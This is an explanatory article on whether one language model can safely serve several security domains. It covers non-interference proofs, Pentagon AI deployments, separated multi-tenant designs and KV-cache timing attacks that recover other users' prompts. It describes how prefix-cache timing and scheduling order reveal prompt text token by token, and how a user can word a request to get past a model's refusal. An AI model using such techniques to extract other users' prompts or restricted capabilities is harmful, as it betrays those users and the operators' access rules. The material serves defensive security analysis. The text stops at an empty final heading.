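# One AI model serving several security domains: what isolation can be guaranteed and where it fails

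## What does it mean for one model to serve several security domains?

A large language model is a program that continues text. A company trains it once to produce a file of numbers, the weights, which any number of people can then use at the same time. Organisations rarely want all those people to see the same things, so they divide them into security domains. A security domain (or just "domain") is a set of users, data and permissions under one access rule, which sets who may read what and who may do what. Hospitals, armies and law firms with rival clients all divide their staff and data this way. A model that serves several domains has to behave differently for each, although its weights are the same for all of them and the text of a request may be the only thing that distinguishes one domain from another.

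Two groups at a military headquarters might use the same model. Cleared planners are preparing to move a brigade to a port in March, and the timetable is secret. Uncleared clerks book travel, order spare parts and answer letters from suppliers. The planners are the high domain, whose information and capabilities need protection. The clerks are the low domain, which must not receive them. Every request comes from a principal, meaning the user, account or program on whose behalf the model works. Usually, the model's only evidence about the principal is a domain marker, which is a line of text such as "the user is an uncleared clerk". The clerks never need the timetable for their work, but much of that work is related to the move, such as fuel, tyres and railway bookings.

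### Information and capabilities

The model may need to treat the planners and the clerks differently in two ways. First, it may need to use different information to answer them. If a planner asks when the brigade will need new tyres, the model may use the timetable, but if a clerk asks, it has to work from the parts catalogue and last year's orders. Second, it may need to limit which capabilities it uses for each group. The planners may be authorised to ask for exploitable flaws in the software that controls an opponent's railway signals, but neither a clerk nor someone who has stolen a clerk's password is.

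An information failure moves a particular fact across domains. For example, the word "March" appears in a letter to a supplier, and nobody can take it back. Even a tiny fact can be enough to cause the full harm. A refusal can also disclose information, as when the model answers freely about every other month but declines the clerk's question about the port in March.

A capability failure can occur even when no secret is involved. The model may have learned to find software flaws entirely from public text, and that skill is stored in the weights, which the model uses for clerks' and planners' requests alike. A clerk can word a request cleverly enough to get past the model's trained refusal and obtain working attack code. Such failures range from giving a useful hint to writing a finished program.

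Information and capabilities have to be tested differently. To test whether a secret date leaks, a tester can in principle change it from March to May, keep everything else the same, and see whether anything changes on the clerk's screen. With capabilities there is nothing to change, so the tester can only try hard to get the withheld help, which the field calls elicitation. A failed attempt may only mean that the tester wasn't good enough. A server could also pass the information test and still give attack code to every clerk who asked.

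Some cases don't fit either description neatly. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* relays a hypothetical one from Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the security vendor Broadcom. An organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply-chain data, equipment readiness figures and deployment information, each properly controlled. Somebody then asks which units are most likely to have readiness problems over the next 60 days. The system combines the sources into an assessment of military weak points that no single document contained. Lee sells security products, but designers of classified databases have long known this difficulty as the aggregation problem. In the headquarters, a clerk with proper access to repair schedules, fuel orders and railway bookings could ask which brigade will travel this spring, and the model might work out the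 answer. A rule about flows between domains would not prevent this, because nothing has crossed from high to low. The headquarters would have to hold less data in the clerks' domain or restrict what the model will work out for them.

### How a server answers a request

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies on the security of hosted language models, divides a hosted model service into five layers. The bottom layer is the supply of weights, together with any adapters (small sets of extra weights trained for one purpose and added to the shared model). The next four, from bottom to top, are the serving engine, the interface that authenticates and bills callers, the application that assembles the text for the model, and what people or other programs do with the output.

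Suppose a clerk asks, "Which tyres fit the older trucks?" The application first builds the context, which is all the text the model receives for one request. The context includes a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, including the domain marker), the earlier turns of the conversation, any documents found by search, and any tool results. The model keeps no memory of the clerk between requests, so the application resends the earlier turns each time to continue the conversation.

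The server then splits the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses its weights and the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The server picks one according to those probabilities, using a seeded random-number generator. It then adds that token to the text and runs the model again. A 300-token answer takes 300 rounds, none of which changes the weights.

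In the usual design, the intermediate results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Later text cannot change them, so the server can keep them instead of processing the whole context again in each round. These stored results are called the KV cache because in each layer of the network they consist of a "key" and a "value", which are two lists of numbers. The KV cache of a planner's request deserves the same protection as the planner's text. Servers can also keep the cache after a request ends and reuse it for another request that begins with the same text, which is called prefix caching. This saves a lot of computation when a thousand clerks' requests all begin with the same system prompt.

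Batching is the other big source of efficiency. In each round the processor must fetch the weights from memory, which takes about as long for thirty requests as for one. So the server runs many requests together, letting new ones join and finished ones leave between rounds. Zhou and colleagues point out that the requests in a batch can come from different tenants (the customers who share the server), and that these efficiencies make hosted models cheaper but also create interference between tenants.

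All this fits into one line:

$O = F(W, C, r, S)$

Here $O$ is what the user can observe, namely the tokens and when they arrive. $W$ is the weights, $C$ the context and $r$ the random seed. $S$ is the serving state, which is whatever the server holds or shares between requests, such as caches, batches, queues and memory. $W$, $C$ and $r$ largely determine the words of the answer, and $S$ mainly affects its timing. $S$ can also occasionally change a word, because processors round their sums and the order in which they add numbers can change with the size of the batch.

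The context has ingredients of its own. Write $q$ for the clerk's question and $M$ for the application state: stored memories, logs, files and documents awaiting retrieval. If $A$ is the application's procedure for assembling the context, then $C = A(q, M)$, and the whole service becomes

$O = F(W, A(q, M), r, S)$.

### Four routes from high to low

Anything that belongs to the planners can reach the clerk's screen only through a term of that formula. Leakage means that what the clerk observes depends in any way on the planners' information, or that the clerk has access to a capability reserved for the planners.

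The weights $W$ are one route by which the planners' domain can affect the clerks'. If a developer trains the model on the planners' documents, $W$ depends on those documents, and every answer to a clerk may too. If all the training text was public, $W$ contains no military secrets, but the clerks still get a model with the same capabilities, because their requests run through the same weights as the planners'. A subtler problem is spillover, where behaviour that a developer trained for the planners' context appears in the clerks'.

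A context can also mix security domains. Suppose a clerk joins a planner's conversation to handle the hotel bookings. The timetable is already in $C$, perhaps next to an instruction not to reveal it, and the same computation that reads the timetable now produces the answer to the clerk.

The serving state can carry information between domains even when no context contains another domain's data. If the planners send a burst of long requests, the queue grows and the clerks' answers slow down, so the clerks learn from the delay that the planners are busy. If the two groups share a cache, a clerk might also learn something about the text of the planners' requests, because a request gets its first token sooner when its opening text is already in the cache.

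Application state is the most ordinary route and probably the easiest to overlook. An assistant with a memory feature can store "brigade moves in March" after a planner's session and bring it up when a clerk asks about trains. A search index can return a secret document because nobody attached the access rule to the index. A clerk who helps maintain the system can read the planners' questions in a log without using the model.

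The random seed is not a separate route between domains as long as the server draws it independently for each request. If all requests draw in turn from a single generator, the number a clerk's request receives depends on how many draws the planners' requests made before it, so the generator belongs to $S$.

### What computer security already knew

In the 1970s users with different clearances already worked on the same time-sharing machines, and the ideas from those years still supply the vocabulary.

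Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) arranges security classes in an ordering. Some pairs of classes are unranked relative to each other, but any two classes have a lowest class at or above both and a highest class at or below both, which makes the ordering a lattice. Information may stay within its class or flow to a higher one, but it may not flow to a lower or unranked one. For the headquarters, the lattice has two classes, low and high. For rival customers A and B of a law firm, it has four: public, A, B, and AB. Class AB holds anything that draws on both customers' information, and neither customer may read it.

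Under this rule, a language model's answer takes the lowest class that ranks at or above everything in its context, because the answer depends on all of it. If the timetable is in the context, every answer counts as secret, even "Good morning". A clerk can see one only through declassification, a deliberate and authorised release from a higher domain to a lower one. Denning also recognised implicit flows, in which information passes without being copied. If a program sets a public variable to 1 when a secret condition holds and to 0 otherwise, anyone who reads the variable learns whether the condition holds. The suspicious refusal about March is an implicit flow.

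Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave a definition of success in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). Take any sequence $w$ of commands to a machine, some from high users and some from low. Let $\text{purge}(w)$ be the same sequence with the high users' commands struck out. The machine has the property of non-interference when, for every $w$,

$\text{out}_{\text{low}}(w) = \text{out}_{\text{low}}(\text{purge}(w))$.

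For the headquarters, this means that if a day's traffic is replayed without the planners' requests, every clerk should get exactly the same output as the first time. If the model samples its words, either each request must keep its seed in the replay, or the comparison must use the probabilities of the answers instead of the answers themselves. The definition covers only what is listed as output. If response times aren't listed, a server can satisfy the equation even though delays in its queue reveal the planners' activity. A proof for an actual server also depends on further conditions about its hardware and software. Non-interference also doesn't restrict which capabilities a clerk can use, so a server can satisfy it while giving a clerk attack code, as long as the clerk would get the same code without the planners logged in.

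Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) is the oldest of these papers, and its subject is in some ways the closest to a hosted model. Lampson asked how a customer can use somebody else's program without that program passing on the customer's data. A program that keeps memory between calls can collect the data and hand it over later, and even the bill can carry information. Lampson also described covert channels, which are not intended for communication, and gave the program's effect on system load as an example. A program can send a message by working the machine hard for a one and idling for a zero, and another program on the same machine can read the message by timing its own work.

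A covert channel in this sense has a sender who uses it on purpose. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as the slowdown when the planners are busy, that carries information about another party's activity. A covert channel can leak data faster because the sender can choose an efficient code, but the remedies for the two overlap. Lampson thought it safer for a confined program to have no memory between calls. A model with fixed weights seems to meet this condition, but the service around it does not, because it keeps caches, logs and saved conversations.

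### Three arrangements under one name

The phrase "one model for both domains" can describe quite different installations, and an assurance about one of them may be worthless for another.

The headquarters could buy two machines, copy the weights to each, and put one machine on the secret network and the other on the office network. Zhou and colleagues call this a dedicated or private deployment, where the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits, and they describe it as common in finance, healthcare and government. The copies share no context, no serving state and, if the administrators are careful, no application state. Provided the weights contain no secrets, nothing a clerk types to the office copy can extract the timetable, because the office machine doesn't hold it. The headquarters needs a second set of hardware, some of it idle at any moment, and has to transfer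 each new version of the model between the networks. Separation alone also doesn't limit capabilities, so the clerks' copy has every ability that the planners' copy has.

Or both groups could send requests to one server, with a separate context for each request. The groups then share $S$, and they also share $M$ unless the application keeps it separate. Zhou and colleagues draw a trust boundary between tenants inside the serving engine. In principle, software can enforce that boundary, because the server handles requests as separate objects and can track which domain each belongs to.

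Even that is lost when a single conversation mixes the domains. Zhou and colleagues also draw a boundary inside the context, and they write that it has "no enforcement point in current models", because the developer's instructions, the user's words and the text of a retrieved web page are all tokens in one sequence. They are mostly concerned with authority at this boundary, such as whether a user can override the developer or text from a web page can pass as a command. The planners are concerned with secrecy, but the same argument applies. A SECRET label in front of the timetable is also just tokens, and whether the model follows it depends on trained behaviour.

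Organisations can combine these arrangements by running separate copies of the model on the secret and office networks, with a shared server on each. People often cause confusion by describing such a system only by the separation between the networks, which leaves out the sharing within each one.

### The Pentagon's networks

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the largest public example. Its unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that approved versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok were added on 31 August 2026. All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the department's highest level for sensitive unclassified data. By then the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million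 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*).

Classified work runs on separate networks. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that Impact Level 6 covers information up to the secret level, and Impact Level 7 covers more tightly restricted data. The War Department has announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI at both levels: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. When OpenAI signed up for the unclassified GenAI.mil in February 2026, it said that classified networks would require a separate agreement, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*.

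OpenAI and Google supply both the classified systems and GenAI.mil, but this doesn't establish that the same weights run on both. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, wrote that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ between the two, and the War Department's announcement lists companies rather than model versions. The classified systems and GenAI.mil could be running identical weights, differently tuned versions of the same model, or different generations of a model.

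OpenAI's promises correspond fairly well to the routes above. Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military* reports two of them. The first, that data in the isolated GenAI.mil system stays inside the government environment, concerns serving state and application state. The second, that OpenAI will not use this data to train its public or commercial models, concerns the weights. Outsiders have no obvious way to check either promise, and the second would need to be reassessed if a developer began training on classified text. Capabilities also differ between the Pentagon's environment and the outside. The Decoder reported that the February deal lifted many of OpenAI's usual usage restrictions for the military but left some safeguards in place.

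It can be hard to establish even which model is running where. Anthropic's Claude was the first advanced model on the Pentagon's classified systems. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 10 September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the migration away from Anthropic was complete and that all the work on the Maven Smart System, the military's main platform for intelligence data, had moved "months ago". MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a copy of a BBC report, cites several people familiar with the matter as saying that Claude was still in wide use in late September, embedded in Maven. In October, MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reported that the department had since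 declared that it no longer used Anthropic products at all. Michael and the BBC's sources cannot both be right about Maven, and a claim that two domains are isolated from each other depends on knowing which models run in each.

The Pentagon has made the conservative choice of separate installations for its secret and unclassified networks, but the problem remains within each network. The 1.7 million users of GenAI.mil may not all read one another's personnel files or contract bids, and a clearance for secret material does not entitle its holder to every secret. The department's AI office (renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026) plans to add more models to the platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

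GenAI.mil's users also want more connections. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil offered no programming interface, no way to build agents and no access to the official's inbox. These figures are one person's impression. Each of the missing features would let the model draw on more application state than a chat window does, and an inbox already holds material from several domains.

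## When can isolation be proved?

An operator can prove isolation for a shared model if nothing that belongs to the planners enters the computation of a clerk's answer. The proof is short, and it works for any model, including a malicious one. It rests on four assumptions:

- The weights are frozen, and nobody trained them on any domain's secrets.
- The context of each request contains only material from that request's own domain.
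- No serving state passes from a planner's request to a clerk's.
- The server draws the random seeds for the clerks' requests independently of anything the planners do.

### Two runs of the same day

The proof compares two runs of the same working day. Let $h$ be everything the planners type, upload and store in the first run, when the brigade leaves in March. In the second run their input is $h'$. The brigade might leave in May instead, or the planners might stay at home and enter nothing. The weights and the clerks' documents, questions and seeds are the same in both runs. This comparison is the basis of non-interference, which *AgentSecBench* (2026) adapts to models that use tools.

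The clerks' requests arrive one after another, and the answer to number $i$ is

$O_i = F(W, A(q_i, M_i), r_i, S_i)$.

In the first request, the clerk asks the same question $q_1$ in both runs. The application looks only in the clerks' store $M_1$, which is also the same in both runs, so it builds the same context. The weights $W$ and the seed $r_1$ are the same by assumption, and the serving state $S_1$ is the same because nothing the planners did could alter it. Every input to $F$ is therefore the same, so the answer is the same.

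Before the second request, the service may save the first answer in the clerks' history, and the clerk may read it and choose the next question accordingly. Since the first answer was the same in both runs, the saved history and the next question are the same as well. The argument then repeats for the second request, the third, and so on through the day, which gives

$O_i(h) = O_i(h')$ for every $i$.

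With fresh seeds each day, the comparison is between probabilities instead. If $O(r)$ is the answer that seed $r$ produces, then

$P(O = o \mid h) = \sum_r P(r)\,\mathbf{1}[O(r) = o] = P(O = o \mid h')$,

where the bracket counts 1 if the seed produces answer $o$ and 0 if it doesn't. The middle expression does not contain $h$, so the clerks' answers carry no information about it. If $h'$ is a day without any planners, the result is Goguen and Meseguer's equation from 1982.

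*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) develops a guarantee of this kind for a small formal language whose programs call language models. Each value has a label, and a result can depend only on inputs with the same label or a lower one. The guarantee accounts for probabilities but is "termination-insensitive", which usually means that it doesn't cover what an observer learns when a program never finishes. Such a guarantee could still hold if a clerk's request hung whenever the brigade was about to move.

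The derivation holds however the model behaves. Even if an enemy had trained it to reveal troop movements in every answer, it would have none to reveal while working on a clerk's request, so it could only invent them. The headquarters doesn't have to inspect the model's goals or test how firmly it refuses. *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) makes the corresponding point about software in general. Designers can attach an unverified program, even a possible Trojan horse, to the secret side of a system if the program cannot directly cause anything that users with low clearance see. They must verify any component that handles both confidential events and events visible to those users, which on a shared server means the software that separates the requests.

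Like any proof of non-interference, this one doesn't restrict what the model can do. Although the planners' data is no longer in the formula, the weights still are, and they contain all of the model's capabilities. An operator who wants to withhold a skill from the clerks needs other methods, and one who combines several of these methods also has to check the combination.

### When an assumption fails

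If the headquarters trains the model on the planners' files, the proof fails at its first step. Training in the May run would have used different files and produced different weights, so $W$ would not be the same in both runs. The proof also requires the weights to stay frozen during use. If a provider keeps training on users' conversations, a planner's session on Tuesday can affect a clerk's answer on Friday. The same applies to smaller models around the main one, such as a safeguard classifier (a separate model that blocks forbidden requests or answers) that engineers retrain on the planners' requests. If all training ended before a secret existed, for example before the planners drew up the timetable, the weights cannot contain it.

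The proof also fails if a clerk's context contains even one planner's document, because the whole answer may then depend on that document and, under Denning's rule, counts as secret. *GIF* (2026) replaces this yes-or-no label with an upper limit on how much information passes from a stretch of the input to the output. It computes the limit from how strongly the model's output responds to small changes in that stretch. A computer-checked proof shows that the limit holds, under assumptions about how regularly the model responds near the given prompt. This is useful where domains must mix, but each limit applies to only one prompt, whereas the two-run argument proves a limit of zero for all prompts.

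The context can also depend on secret documents without containing any of them. Many search engines rank results partly by how rare each search word is in the whole collection. If the planners add fifty secret papers about the port to a shared index, "port" becomes a more common word. This can change the order of the clerks' own results, even if a filter removes every secret paper. The clerk's context then differs between the two runs. A separate index for each domain avoids this.

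A proof that covers only the text of answers may still hold when domains share a queue, because a queue mostly affects response times. It would not hold when they share a semantic cache, which reuses a stored answer when a new question has a similar meaning. Such a cache could show a clerk an answer written for a planner, word for word. Zhou and colleagues list semantic caching among the features through which tenants can affect one another.

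The proof also assumes that the server knows which requests come from clerks. It offers no protection against a thief with a planner's password, because the server treats the thief as a planner in both runs. It also doesn't protect the timetable if a planner pastes it into a letter to the clerks, because the clerks' input then contains the secret.

An auditor can check most of these assumptions by reading configuration files, access rules and training records, which is usually easier than predicting what a model will write. The auditor must repeat the check after every change, because the proof holds only while the installation meets the assumptions.

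### Secure parts, insecure whole

A real service has many parts, including a login gateway, a search index, a serving engine and a log collector, and proving each one secure does not necessarily prove that the whole is secure. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) is the classic treatment of why.

In a standard example, a device takes two secret bits, $a$ and $b$, from the planners and tosses a fair coin to get a third, $k$. It sends $k$ to the planners and $a \oplus b \oplus k$ to the clerks, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Because $k$ is random, the clerks are equally likely to receive 0 or 1 whatever $a$ and $b$ are, so the device on its own reveals nothing to them. But if someone connects the planners' output back to the second secret input, $b$ becomes equal to $k$. The clerks then receive $a \oplus k \oplus k$,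 which equals $a$ because any bit cancels itself. A rule against flows from high to low would not have forbidden this connection, because it runs from the secret side back to the secret side.

The device is secure only on average over coin tosses, since changing $a$ changes the clerks' bit when $k$ is held at 0. The two-run derivation proves the stronger property that, for each seed, both runs give the same answer. Parts with this property can be combined more safely. If no secret output feeds a low input and each part responds only to earlier signals, then every signal the clerks see depends only on earlier low signals and on seeds unrelated to the planners, however the secret sides are wired together. An engineer who knows only that a component's output has the right probabilities can't rely on this guarantee.

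*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) shows that whether security properties still hold when two systems are combined depends on how the systems are connected. The properties generally hold when the systems run side by side without a connection. Several also hold in a cascade, where one system's output feeds the next. Fewer hold with feedback, where signals return to the system they came from. Separability is one that does. It requires that any history on the clerks' side can occur together with any history on the planners' side. This is very strict, because it also rules out harmless upward flows, such as the clerks' parts orders reaching the planners.

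Later work made the conditions less restrictive. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that non-interference survives composition without feedback, and gave a method of connecting systems that preserves it when there is feedback. Mantel found a property that survives any connection. It is weaker than an established property called forward correctability, and therefore probably easier to verify. Much of this theory covers only which outputs are possible, not how likely they are, which is too coarse for a language model. If the word "March" appeared in 2% of answers in one run and 90% in the other, it would be possible in both, but a clerk could learn the date from a handful of answers.

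Services built on language models often feed their outputs back in as inputs. An agent's output becomes a tool call, and its result enters the next context. Logs from one week may become searchable documents the next. Each such loop needs its own isolation check, even if every component in it has already passed one.

McLean also showed that a correct implementation of a secure specification can introduce a leak. For example, a specification might allow the server to answer waiting clerks in any order. An engineer then writes a scheduler that chooses the order based on how busy the planners are. The scheduler complies with the specification, but the clerks can now infer the planners' workload from the order in which replies arrive.

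Official approvals have had a similar problem. American evaluation rules of the 1980s allowed certain highly rated machines to hold data from Unclassified to Secret, or from Confidential to Top Secret, but allowed no machine to hold both Unclassified and Top Secret data. Connecting one machine of each kind at the Secret level created a system that held both, even though each machine was approved.

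### How operators try to meet the conditions

The oldest method is to use one computer for different security levels at different times, which Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* calls "periods processing". Security officers worried about Top Secret data left in memory or on the hard drive, and some sites bought machines only for highly classified work. A dedicated system for each level is often prohibitively expensive, according to Red Hat's *Multi-Level Security (MLS)*.

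Operators of language models have much the same choice. They can run one instance of the model per domain, each with its own cache and retrieval store, or let the domains take turns on one instance and wipe it between turns. The weights can stay loaded during a wipe, since they are the same for every domain, but the caches, conversations and temporary files must be erased. The turns also need a fixed length, because otherwise a clerk can tell from the wait how much work the planners had.

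*Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines separate instances with wiping. Each department of a company is a tenant with its own model instance, vector store (a database that finds documents by similarity of meaning) and path for access rules. The instances can be containers, virtual machines or private clouds, so the separation may be in software. In the trial, the personnel department held salary records, finance held budget plans, and research and development held notes on algorithms.

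In one test, Zhang and colleagues used prompts such as a request from another department for the personnel department's salaries. They report that no prompt succeeded, but they don't say how many they tried. Success would have required a configuration error, because an instance without the salary records cannot reveal them. In the other tests, 2 of 35 attacks on the vector stores' passwords succeeded, and 2 of 20 log entries visible to a tenant contained leaked material. The paper combines these results into a 92% defence rate over 55 tests. That figure mixes attempted break-ins with log entries, so it doesn't estimate the chance of a leak in any particular deployment. The failures came from weak or exposed passwords and a shared logging pipeline, not from the model's behaviour.

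The wiping was less reliable. In 30 trials of deleting files from the user's own computer, with software crashes as the threat, 3 left data behind. In 30 trials of deleting data on the server, 4 failed, because of lost connections, a server crash and a locked file. The application sends the deletion request only once, so if a network fault blocks it, the data stays in place. A timer meant to start the wipe failed in 2 of 10 trials. Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 76.75%, but one of the four figures they averaged is an assumed 50% for screen capture, which they did not measure. The three measured tests succeeded in 61 of 70 trials, or 87%. If faults were as frequent as in the trials, a headquarters that wiped its server twice a day would have a failure roughly every four days.

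### What US cloud rules require

The Pentagon's own rules accept software separation in some places and insist on separate hardware in others. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a security guide from the Defense Information Systems Agency, sets the requirements by impact level:

| Impact level | Typical data | Required separation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information, such as websites | Nothing beyond the civilian government's "Moderate" cloud standard |
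| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | Strong virtual separation from other customers, who may use the same hardware |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information and unclassified national security systems | Virtual separation between federal tenants, physical separation from everyone else |
| 6 | Information up to Secret | A dedicated, closed infrastructure in an approved facility, with virtual separation between the federal tenants inside it |

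Virtual separation means separation by software, such as virtual machines, encryption and access rules. DISA's reasons for caution include flaws in that software, the cloud provider's privileged staff, and the possibility that police seize a disk holding several customers' data. The January 2025 text marks the Level 5 rules as under review. A companion guide from August 2025, in the copy hosted by STIG Viewer (2025), repeats the requirement for dedicated infrastructure at Level 6.

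Cloud companies divide their infrastructure this way. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is approved at Level 2 for its ordinary US regions, at Levels 4 and 5 for its GovCloud regions, and at Level 6 for a separate Secret Region.

Under these rules, the planners' secret timetable and the clerks' unclassified work belong on different infrastructure. Two groups of planners with different secrets may still share hardware at Level 6, as long as software keeps them apart, and so may military tenants on GenAI.mil at Level 5. DISA's separation rules cover servers, storage and networks, so a service could satisfy them and still put two groups' documents into one context.

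### The price of separate copies

The memory for the weights is the number of parameters $P$ times the bytes per parameter $b$. With a separate copy for each of $n$ domains, the extra memory compared with one shared copy is

$(n - 1) \times P \times b$.

One copy of a model with 70 billion parameters at 16-bit precision (2 bytes per parameter) needs 140 GB. Ten domains with their own copies need 1,400 GB, which is 1,260 GB more than if they shared one.

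The KV cache narrows the gap, because every active request needs its own cache under either arrangement. Suppose the model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token in each, at 2 bytes per number. A context of 8,000 tokens then takes about 2.6 GB, and 40 requests at once take about 105 GB. The shared server needs 245 GB in total and the ten separate ones need 1,505 GB, about six times as much. If each processor has 80 GB of memory, and ignoring working space, the shared server needs 4 processors and the separate ones need 20 in total.

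Separate copies also handle bursts badly. With two processors per copy, each domain has room for seven such requests. If the planners send ten at once, three must wait, even if the other nine copies are idle. Each copy also gains less from batching because it has only a few requests to run together. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the hardware for one instance of a large model costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

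Lower precision reduces the memory needed but usually also reduces quality. At 4 bits per parameter, one copy takes 35 GB and ten copies take 350 GB. A domain with simple needs could use a smaller model. Ten copies of a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits take 140 GB, the same as one copy of the large model at 16 bits.

The two-run proof also allows all ten domains to read a single copy of the weights, because the weights are the same in both runs. The copy must be read-only, and each domain must have its own caches, stores and logs. This arrangement needs only 245 GB, the same as the ordinary shared server. The proof can cover the text of the answers, but the domains still compete for the same processors, so it doesn't cover response times unless each domain gets fixed time slots that stay empty when it has no work.

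## Can one domain's prompts show in another's response times?

A headquarters that runs one copy of the weights for two domains can save more computing resources by sharing the KV cache too, so that prefix caching works across both. But if a clerk's prompt in one domain begins with the same text as a prompt that a planner in the other sent a few minutes earlier, the clerk's answer starts sooner, and the clerk may be able to work out why. A proof that covers only the text of answers doesn't rule out this leak.

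### How a server recognises repeated text

The server stores processed text in blocks. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, puts 16 tokens in each block and files the block under a key, which it computes with a hash function. A hash function turns any input into a short string of digits, and two different inputs practically never produce the same string. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, writes the keys as

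$h_0 = H(\text{tokens}_{0..B-1})$ and $h_j = H(h_{j-1}, \text{tokens}_{jB..(j+1)B-1})$,

where $B$ is the number of tokens in a block and $H$ is the hash function. Each key after the first includes the key before it, so it depends on all the text from the start of the prompt to the end of its own block. When a request arrives, the server looks up its keys in order and reuses the stored blocks until it reaches a key that isn't in the cache. It then has to process the rest of the prompt.

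The formula doesn't include the sender's identity, so if a planner and then a clerk send prompts with the same opening, the keys match and the clerk's request reuses the planner's blocks. SGLang, another popular engine, arranges the stored text as a tree instead of a list of keys, but it also matches text regardless of who sent it.

Addagada measured the effect with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on an Nvidia A100 processor. Given a 2,119-token prompt, the model took 149.6 milliseconds to produce its first token when the text was new and 32.8 milliseconds when it was already in the cache. Reuse saved about 117 milliseconds, so the processor handled roughly 18 prompt tokens per millisecond.

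Suppose the planners' movement form is also 2,119 tokens long, and the clerks have a blank copy that lacks only the month. If the month is in the fourth block, a clerk who fills in the right one matches all 132 full blocks and waits about 33 milliseconds. A wrong month changes the fourth key and, because the keys are chained, every key after it. The server then recomputes 129 blocks, and the clerk waits about 147 milliseconds. If the month is in the last full block, a wrong guess makes the server recompute only one extra block, which adds less than a millisecond and is hard to distinguish from other delays. The clerk can't confirm a result by repeating the guess, because the first attempt puts the guessed text in the cache and makes the second one fast whether or not it was right.

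The effect occurs in more than one engine. Addagada repeated the measurement with llama.cpp on an Apple M4 computer, where a 781-token opening took 1,861 milliseconds when new and 173 milliseconds from the cache.

Operators can reduce the exposure by putting a user or request identifier near the start of the prompt. Addagada points out that a service which does this already isolates its users almost completely, because their cache keys differ from the first block onwards. The service also loses all cache reuse between users. But an identifier that other users can guess and type themselves would give little protection.

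### What attackers have recovered

The difficulty of an attack depends mostly on how much of the prompt the attacker already knows. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, an unknown 16-token block has $152{,}000^{16}$ (about $10^{83}$) possible contents, and the attacker has to get all sixteen tokens right before the response speeds up. Addagada contrasts this with prompts built from a form, where the attacker knows everything except one field. An eight-digit account number leaves $10^8$ possibilities, and the month of a troop movement leaves twelve. Checking whether a particular account number is in the cache takes one request.

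Researchers have nevertheless recovered free text from systems that match shorter stretches. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that reconstructs a prompt one token at a time. A specially trained model guesses the next token, and the response time shows whether the guess is right. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists the attack's average success rate as 89%, at about 113 requests per token. A 100-token prompt would therefore take more than 11,000 requests, and the victim's text would have to stay in the cache throughout. Addagada notes that vLLM has since dropped the one-token blocks that this form of the attack needs.

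*I Know What You Asked* (Wu and colleagues), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, introduced an attack called PromptPeek. It exploits engines that first serve the requests with the longest cached opening. A request with a correct guess moves ahead of others in the queue, so the attacker can use the order in which answers return instead of measuring small differences in time. Chu and colleagues give its success rates as 99% for user inputs, 98% for prompt templates and 95% for whole prompts, at 148 to 306 requests per token. These results depend on that scheduling rule, and an engine that serves requests strictly in order of arrival doesn't reveal the same signal.

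*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) repeated several attacks on a 500-sample corpus built around medical consultations. In the Early Bird attack, the attacker chose from 467 possible tokens. Without any defence, the attack found the right token in 92.4% of cases on a 14-billion-parameter model, 33.4% on an 8-billion one and 6.2% on a 1.8-billion one. Another attack, InputSnatch, had to find both a name and a medical condition, each from a list of 500. It succeeded in 59.4%, 34.2% and 0% of cases on the same three models.

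Larger models leak more because they take longer to process the same text, so reusing cached text saves more time. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *CacheSolidarity*. They also found that the gap in response time between new and cached text grows with the length of the cached opening, shrinks on faster processors, and is hidden by queueing delays when the server is busy. When they ran an automatic detector of personal information on public collections of prompts, it flagged between 19% and 27% of the prompts in chat and assistant logs.

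Outsiders can look for such sharing in commercial services too. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares response times for prompts that should be in the cache and prompts that should not, using 250 samples per test. If the times differ by more than chance would explain, the service is reusing text. Auditors can send the first copy of a prompt from the same account or a different one, so the test can also show whether the service reuses text across accounts. The audit neither needs nor recovers secret text, so it can establish that the channel exists, but not how much of a real customer's prompt an attacker could learn.

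### What the defences guarantee and what they cost

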